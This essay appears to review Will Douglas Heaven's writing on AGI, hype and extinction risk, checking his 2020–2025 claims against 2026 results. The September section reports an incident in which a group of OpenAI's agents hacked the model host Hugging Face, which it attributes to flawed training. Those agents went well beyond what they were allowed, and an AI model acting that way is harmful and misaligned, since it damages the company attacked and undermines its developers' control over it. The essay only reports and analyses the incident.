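In the essay, Heaven suggests to David Krueger that AGI sounds like an article of faith. Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks AGI may be about five years away and will probably kill everybody. He calls this "completely backwards", since for him the article of faith is that AGI won't happen. He adds that nobody knows for sure, but he sees no obvious reason why it won't.

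Krueger is right that "AGI will never come" is also a prediction and needs support. But he goes too far if he means that the absence of an obvious obstacle makes five years likely. There may be no obvious reason why people can't settle on Mars, but we can infer very little from that about when they will. Goertzel's reply has a similar weakness. He pointed out that wise pundits had declared human flight and electrical power impossible too, but other pundits correctly said the same about perpetual motion.

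The social history is still relevant. If a belief would have spread through Silicon Valley whether or not it was true, the number of people there who hold it is poor evidence for it. But the history can't refute their arguments, and it also includes people changing their minds in response to evidence. Goertzel says that AGI came to seem more plausible in 2023 because GPT-4 worked better than researchers had expected, which is a good reason to revise a forecast.

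### Is a later date an excuse?

Heaven's main example of believers refusing to learn is the reaction to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 after months of promotion. Many people found it disappointing. Believers moved their predictions back instead of concluding that AGI wasn't attainable, or at least not with a language model. Heaven allows that "maybe they're right". But he then quotes Cohen about People Unlimited, a group in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When members died, the others decided they must have done something wrong.

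Moving a date is often the correct response to disappointing news. Suppose that, before GPT-5's release, someone gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2028, a 50% chance of arriving later and a 20% chance of never arriving, and that a disappointing GPT-5 was half as likely in the first case as in the other two. After the disappointment, the chance of AGI by 2028 falls to about 18%, while the chance of a later arrival rises to 59% and the chance of never to 24%. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Most of the lost probability goes to later dates. To an outsider this looks just like making excuses, but an honest forecaster also raises the chance of "never" a little. Heaven doesn't name anyone who failed to do this.

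Heaven's own magazine published better evidence about how believers reacted. Garrison Lovely's December 2025 article, *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, drew on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Most said their timelines to dangerous systems had lengthened slightly over the past year. Some were relieved, and the researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described a much larger shift in the other direction. She said people had long expected AGI to be many decades away, but most estimates now ranged from a few years to 20. People Unlimited's doctrine stayed the same after every death, whereas the predicted dates in these forecasts moved much closer over several years and then back a little.

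Lovely's interviews do give Heaven some support. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the case for worrying "isn't about imminence". That is reasonable, but it also means that no single disappointing model could be strong evidence against the case. Lovely also interviewed prominent people who were already worried, so their continued worry isn't surprising.

GPT-5 was also a messy test. Lovely notes that it got state-of-the-art benchmark scores, but that technical bugs and OpenAI's sudden withdrawal of its older models, which it soon reversed, overshadowed any progress. Two White House officials, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, nevertheless said that events had proved the doomers wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecast, called their posts "deranged and/or dishonest".

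### The costs

Heaven thinks belief in AGI does harm even if AGI never arrives. OpenAI and Nvidia had just announced a partnership of up to $100 billion, with at least 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a deal with the chipmaker AMD for another six gigawatts. Christopher Symons, chief AI scientist at the health-care startup Lirio, calls it "a huge missed opportunity" to put such resources into something nebulous when there are real problems to solve. Tina Law, who studies technology policy at the University of California, Davis, worries that lobbyists distract lawmakers with talk of extinction. Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech thinks comparing AGI to the atomic bomb will distort foreign policy. Heaven himself complains that AGI gives people "a free pass to be lazy" about problems that need international cooperation, because a machine will supposedly solve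 them later.

These consequences show how much a mistake about AGI would matter, but they don't show that anyone has made one. If Krueger's five-year estimate is about right, lawmakers who spend time on AGI aren't being distracted. Heaven also writes that existential risk has sidelined inequality, but he doesn't give an example of a policy that lost out. Someone can expect AGI soon and still think that racing to build it is a terrible idea, and Krueger agrees with part of Heaven's complaint. He thinks the industry neglects things like better health care in its single-minded pursuit of AGI, and that people in the field have a long list of objections to AGI as a goal.

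### Can you turn intelligence up?

At the end of the essay, Heaven argues directly against AGI. He says the case for it is that AI has improved very fast and will keep improving. Leaving aside whether it will, the case still depends on the claim that intelligence is a commodity you can get more of with the right data, computing power or neural network. "And it's not," he writes. Smart people are brilliant in some areas and not in others, and some Nobel Prize winners are really bad at playing the piano or caring for their children.

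This is the weakest argument in the essay. A machine's scores in chemistry, programming, law and other subjects can be very uneven and still all go up. To be an AGI in Heaven's sense, the machine has to reach the human level in a wide range of subjects, but nobody has to combine the scores into a single quantity called intelligence. The Nobel winner plays the piano poorly because practice takes years and she spent those years in the laboratory. A company, by contrast, can train one program on both subjects, or train two programs and run them together.

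In 2020, Heaven attributed GPT-3's gains partly to its size, which is an example of what he now says can't happen. He could say that only the model's skill with text had improved, not its intelligence, but then he would have to explain the difference, which he didn't do in 2020 and doesn't do here.

An anonymous reader on a forum discussing the essay also objected that even if no machine could outthink a particularly clever person, a data center might do the work of a thousand experts, or complete a decade of study in an afternoon. Speed and the number of copies certainly are quantities, and a company can buy more of both.

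Heaven would have an easier time defending the modest claim that extra computing power may improve the skills developers train and measure without improving the rest. A rising line on a chart therefore doesn't show that a machine is getting better at everything. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further than Heaven and argues that AGI is impossible, because building it would require modeling systems that mathematics can't adequately model. Its opponents reply that brains are physical and computers can in principle simulate physical systems, so a computer could do whatever a brain does. Both sides of that dispute give premises that can be examined, whereas Heaven mostly asserts his conclusion.

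### How people responded

Mind Matters, which belongs to a center that promotes "human exceptionalism", quoted the closing argument with approval and added its own reason, that everything in the universe has limits. That is true, but it doesn't establish whether the limit for machines is below the human level. In *The fear that AI machines will soon be smarter than humans* (2025), the Genetic Literacy Project reprinted an extract under a headline that called the fear "just another conspiracy theory", without Heaven's "not exactly". Heaven himself discussed the essay on a podcast episode called *AGI Is a Conspiracy Theory*.

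Other writers were making similar arguments without replying to him. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, which fits Heaven's history of Yudkowsky and Thiel. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult*, is far harsher than Heaven, calling the believers "kooks". She describes AGI as a class of sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings, which makes it easy to ridicule. Heaven defines AGI only as a machine that matches people at cognitive tasks, so his essay at least targets something serious researchers are trying to build.

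### The hype correction

Lovely's article was part of *Hype Correction*, an MIT Technology Review package about what generative AI could and couldn't do. Heaven wrote the opening essay, *The great AI hype correction of 2025*. It is more balanced than the essay he had published six weeks earlier. He calls 2025 "a year of reckoning" in which AI companies failed to keep their promises, and says new models no longer improve on their predecessors as much as they once did. He compares the models to smartphones, which now change little from year to year.

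But he also warns against overcorrecting. He writes that "AI is really good!" and points out that GPT-5 followed o1 and o3, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which had introduced a new way to improve the technology. "That doesn't sound like hitting a wall to me," he says. In October he had faulted believers for not treating GPT-5 as evidence against AGI, but in December he looked at the models around it and decided, roughly as the believers had, that one disappointing release didn't show much.

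He is careful with statistics too. A widely quoted MIT study found that 95% of businesses that tried AI got no value from it. Heaven explains that the figure counted custom systems that companies hadn't expanded beyond a pilot within six months. It left out employees' use of their own chatbot accounts, which happened at around 90% of the companies surveyed. Researchers at the freelancing company Upwork found that AI agents working alone failed at many straightforward tasks, but did much better alongside people who knew the job. Heaven concludes that AI "cannot replace humans", though he also writes that this may change.

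On the third question he is blunter than in October. He writes that it has become "obvious" that language models are "not the doorway" to AGI. His evidence is a November interview in which Ilya Sutskever said that the models generalize dramatically worse than people. Sutskever helped create the technology, so his opinion deserves weight, but one expert's opinion doesn't make something obvious. Sutskever also still expects AGI to arrive by some route. Heaven's claim is also in tension with his October essay. If AGI is too vague for anyone to say what would count as reaching it, it is hard to see how he can be sure that language models don't lead to it.

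## What did he write in 2026, and how have his earlier claims fared?

In April 2026, Heaven again wrote about the gap between promises and results in *The missing step between hype and profit*. According to daily.dev's summary of the article, the first step is the hype, the third is the transformation that AI companies promise, and nobody has filled in the second. His main evidence is a study by the company Mercor of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Agents built on the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind failed to complete most of 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law. Heaven makes an exception for coding, where AI is already useful. He wants model makers to be more open and tests to resemble real work.

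The Mercor study avoids the problem with bar exams that he described in 2023, because it tests agents on the work itself. It is decent evidence that the agents of early 2026 couldn't do these jobs alone, but weaker evidence that they had no economic value, since a lawyer can save time with a draft that still needs finishing.

*Five things you need to know about AI* followed in June. In September he returned to the fourth question, whether AI could kill everyone.

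### The September argument about extinction

That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives", in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

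Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also published an essay asking developers to slow down work on language models. He listed dangers including cyberattacks, bioterrorism and severe economic damage. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Heaven responded on 14 September with *The AI industry has taken a doomer turn. What now?*, asking readers to consider how hard this agreement is to believe. Only a few months earlier, Musk and Altman had been attacking each other's reputations in court.

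Part of the alarm came from an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the standfirst in the magazine's Japanese edition, the cause was flawed models whose training had failed, not models that were too clever. The standfirst also raises the question of whether the executives want to limit the risk or deal with crises at their own companies. A three-point summary by Anthropic's Claude 3, placed above the article, gives the same cause and adds that a slowdown would mainly let the companies sort out their internal chaos, and that real safety requires them to be more transparent. Heaven didn't write the summary and may not have written the standfirst, but the two describe his argument the same way.

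The diagnosis is useful because, if the training went wrong, the attack doesn't show that a superintelligence is near. But it isn't very reassuring, since many people who fear AI expect training to go wrong, with developers accidentally giving a system a different goal from the one they intended. Bad training also doesn't rule out cleverness as a cause. The attack needed both, because a badly trained model with no skill at hacking would have been harmless. Heaven made a similar point in 2023, when he wrote that dumb machines with too much leeway could cause a disaster.

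His suspicion of the executives is reasonable but hard to test. Rivals would welcome a joint slowdown if they all wanted to slow down but were each afraid of being overtaken, or if they all needed time to clean up a mess. Their agreement fits both explanations, which is a good reason to ask for transparency. According to *Who's liable when AI agents go rogue?*, another article in the magazine, OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the July attack. US state laws require a report only in extreme cases, such as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

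In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, which the magazine also ran in September, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argue that the attack was fundamentally a security failure. They object to calling the model "rogue" because this shifts blame from the company to its product. Their complaint about wording is fair, and it is compatible with Heaven's slightly different diagnosis, since a company can train a model badly and then fail to contain it.

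Other magazines covered the same debate. On the day Heaven's article appeared, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. In The Intercept, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. Heaven shares Lennard's distrust of the executives. Futrelle's and Lennard's positions conflict less than their headlines suggest, since a government could regulate both data centers and dangerous models.

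### "Am I going to die?"

MIT Technology Review held an online subscriber event on whether AI will kill us all, and received more questions than it could answer in half an hour. On 18 September, it published written answers as *Could AI really kill us all? Your questions, answered.* One reader asked, in effect, "Am I going to die?" The article names two respondents, Heaven and the AI reporter Grace Huckins. Huckins signed one of the two answers to this question, so the other is almost certainly Heaven's.

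Heaven puts the chance that AI will kill the reader above zero. He says an unlucky reader might get caught in a strange accident in the near future, such as a swarm of AI agents attacking critical infrastructure, and admits that such scenarios feel less far-fetched than they once did. He considers it possible but unlikely that AI will design a new pathogen, or that the world economy will collapse and lead to war and famine. He flatly rejects the idea that AI will kill all of humanity, which he associates with apocalyptic science fiction.

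Huckins also thinks extinction is unlikely, but she is less dismissive of the people who predict it. She points out that AI-equipped drones have already killed people in Ukraine, and expects AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals to claim victims before long. She describes the doomers as odd but deeply knowledgeable. She writes that over the past few years they have been uncomfortably accurate in forecasting what AI would be able to do and how hard it would be to make it behave as people want. She thinks people should take their worst predictions seriously, but doesn't conclude that those predictions will come true.

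Huckins has the stronger argument here. If someone's view of AI correctly predicts both fast progress and misbehaving models, the whole view deserves more credit than before, including its untested parts. But a great deal has to happen between a model misbehaving and every human dying, so someone could correctly predict the misbehavior and still be wrong about extinction.

Heaven could reply that killing everyone is far harder than killing a lot of people. A pathogen might miss remote islands, and a famine would leave survivors. This is a good argument for considering extinction much less likely than catastrophe, but it doesn't justify a "no", especially when he has just allowed that AI might design a pathogen. It also doesn't address permanent ruin short of extinction.

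### The self-loathing AI journalist

On 5 October Heaven published *People really hate AI, so why can’t they get enough?* He begins with a call that summer to the head of Springboards, a startup building a language model that gives a wider range of responses than mainstream models do. The executive called Springboards a self-loathing AI company that wasn't sure it liked what it was doing, and Heaven replied that he must be a self-loathing AI journalist. He tells readers he was joking and loves his job. But he says he will never like much of what the technology has become, since hype has distorted it, zealots have manipulated it and nobody can get away from it.

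He then gives figures on how common these mixed feelings are. According to the Pew Research Center, more American adults expect AI to be bad for them and society than expect it to be good, and young people are especially gloomy. In a Gallup poll in May 2026, 71% of American adults opposed a new AI data center in their area, while 53% opposed a new nuclear power plant. An NBC poll in March found AI less popular than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Yet half of American adults now use chatbots, more than twice the share in 2023.

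The title makes this sound more paradoxical than it is, since people fly a lot and still don't want to live beside an airport. According to the article's summary, which Claude 3 also wrote, Heaven thinks people resent the way companies force AI on them, not the technology itself. That probably explains some of the irritation, but hardly the data-center figure, which is about what gets built nearby. Axios notes that Americans were already souring on AI over jobs and power bills before extinction became a mainstream subject.

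### Checking the old claims

In December 2025, Heaven asked, "How will we view this technology a year or five from now?", a question MIT Technology Review later quoted. The first year is now up, and several of his claims from 2020 and 2025 can be compared with what has happened since. The 2020 claims were about GPT-3. Later models can show whether the faults he described were specific to GPT-3 or common to language models in general, but not whether he misjudged GPT-3 itself.

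#### Cut and paste

The clearest evidence against "cut-and-paste" as a general description comes from 3-SAT, a problem that starts with a list of conditions on *n* true-or-false variables. Each condition specifies a value for each of three variables, and is met if at least one of them has its specified value. The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the choices takes 2^n steps, so each extra variable doubles the work.

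There were faster methods, but they all still took exponential time. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, this was unavoidable, since for some fixed number *d* above zero, no algorithm could solve every case in fewer than roughly 2^(dn) steps. Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). The notation o(n) means the exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so the algorithm eventually beats 2^(dn) however small *d* is. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis, with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

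This is a particularly good test because many published results assumed the opposite, that the hypothesis was true. A program that could only recombine snippets about 3-SAT would most likely have produced a confident paragraph about why no such algorithm exists.

In the same month, OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI, came in November. Gebru and Bender argue that the mathematics AI companies showed off over the summer was less novel than it looked. Even if they are right, their objection doesn't apply to the autumn results.

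These proofs surely recombine known techniques to some extent, but most proofs by people do too. If "cut-and-paste" covers that, it isn't a criticism. A better qualification is that the results don't show that a larger GPT-3 would have produced such proofs by prediction alone. GPT-3 learned only to predict text, while developers train reasoning models further on solving problems.

Unlike the GPT-3 demonstrations of 2020, one large batch of results also came with a failure rate. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 research problems in mathematics. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with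 a single prompt each. That is a success rate of about 9%, counting partial progress as success.

#### Common sense

Heaven's other complaint in 2020 was that GPT-3 made ridiculous mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues deliberately made the test hard for models by building its questions from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

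So "a total lack of common sense" is no longer a fair description of the best models, though they still make obvious mistakes. Some of the drop to 86% comes from requiring five correct answers in a row. If a model has a 3% chance of error on each try, and the errors are independent, it will get all five right only 86% of the time. But people who rely on a model every day need it to be right repeatedly, and a model that can refute a famous hypothesis may still embarrass them by getting wrong something a child would get right.

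The remaining mistakes also differ in kind from GPT-3's. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. GPT-3's mistakes, such as treating grape juice as lethal in a test by Marcus and Davis, were about everyday events described in words.

#### Slowing down

Of Heaven's 2025 claims, the one that has aged worst is that new models no longer improve on their predecessors as much as they once did. When FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, added its top tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Some of that rise may have come before Heaven wrote in December 2025, but the proofs from autumn 2026 came afterward.

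Models have improved in subjects other than mathematics. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many disciplines, the best score in the original paper of early 2025 was 8%. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

Heaven compared new models to new smartphones. The comparison may still feel right to somebody who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails, because each release does that job about as well as the last. But he had made a broader claim about the models, not just about what ordinary users notice.

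| Claim | Date | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's successes read like cut-and-paste jobs | July 2020 | Wrong as a description of later models. One of Anthropic's found an algorithm that contradicted a standard assumption. |
| GPT-3 has "a total lack of common sense" | July 2020 | No longer true of the best models, but Kelly and colleagues found that they are still inconsistent. |
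| Such tools will improve chatbots, help people write code, power misinformation bots and help children cheat | July 2020 | Correct. Half of American adults use chatbots, according to Heaven's October article, and AI writes most of the leading labs' code. |
| Putting many skills into one trained network is one of the biggest open challenges | October 2020 | Developers have largely met it. A single model can write essays, programs and proofs. |
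| Models no longer improve as much as they once did | December 2025 | Wrong, judging by the scores in mathematics and other subjects. |
| AI "cannot replace humans", though this may change | December 2025 | Partly right. Agents failed most of Mercor's tasks, as daily.dev reports, but they do much better at coding. |
| GPT-3 has no "genuine smarts", and even a one-brain system wouldn't be a "true intelligence" | July and October 2020 | No capability result settles this. |
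| Intelligence isn't something you can get more of with data or computing power | October 2025 | Skills have risen in many subjects at once. No capability result settles whether that is more intelligence. |
| Language models are "not the doorway" to AGI | December 2025 | Not settled, and much less "obvious" than he thought. |

### What the results can't settle

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a result about 3-SAT, and it doesn't show whether the model understood what it was doing. People who think understanding means being able to use ideas correctly in new situations will say that it did. Bender can accept the proof and still say that it didn't, based on her octopus argument. Heaven can do the same, since he never spelled out his standard for "true intelligence".

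The results do, however, take away his original evidence. The models now rarely make absurd mistakes in text, and they have found proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. Anyone who still says the models have no genuine smarts needs an argument that doesn't depend on their doing badly.

People could test the "doorway" claim if they agreed on what AGI is. If it means expert performance at most mental work, the models of December 2026 are much closer than those of a year earlier, and most of the remaining gap is in reliability, vision and long jobs outside coding. If it means humanlike thought, nobody knows how to measure the gap. The rival forecasts aren't due yet. Ben Goertzel's date for AGI is 2029, and David Krueger's five years run until 2030.
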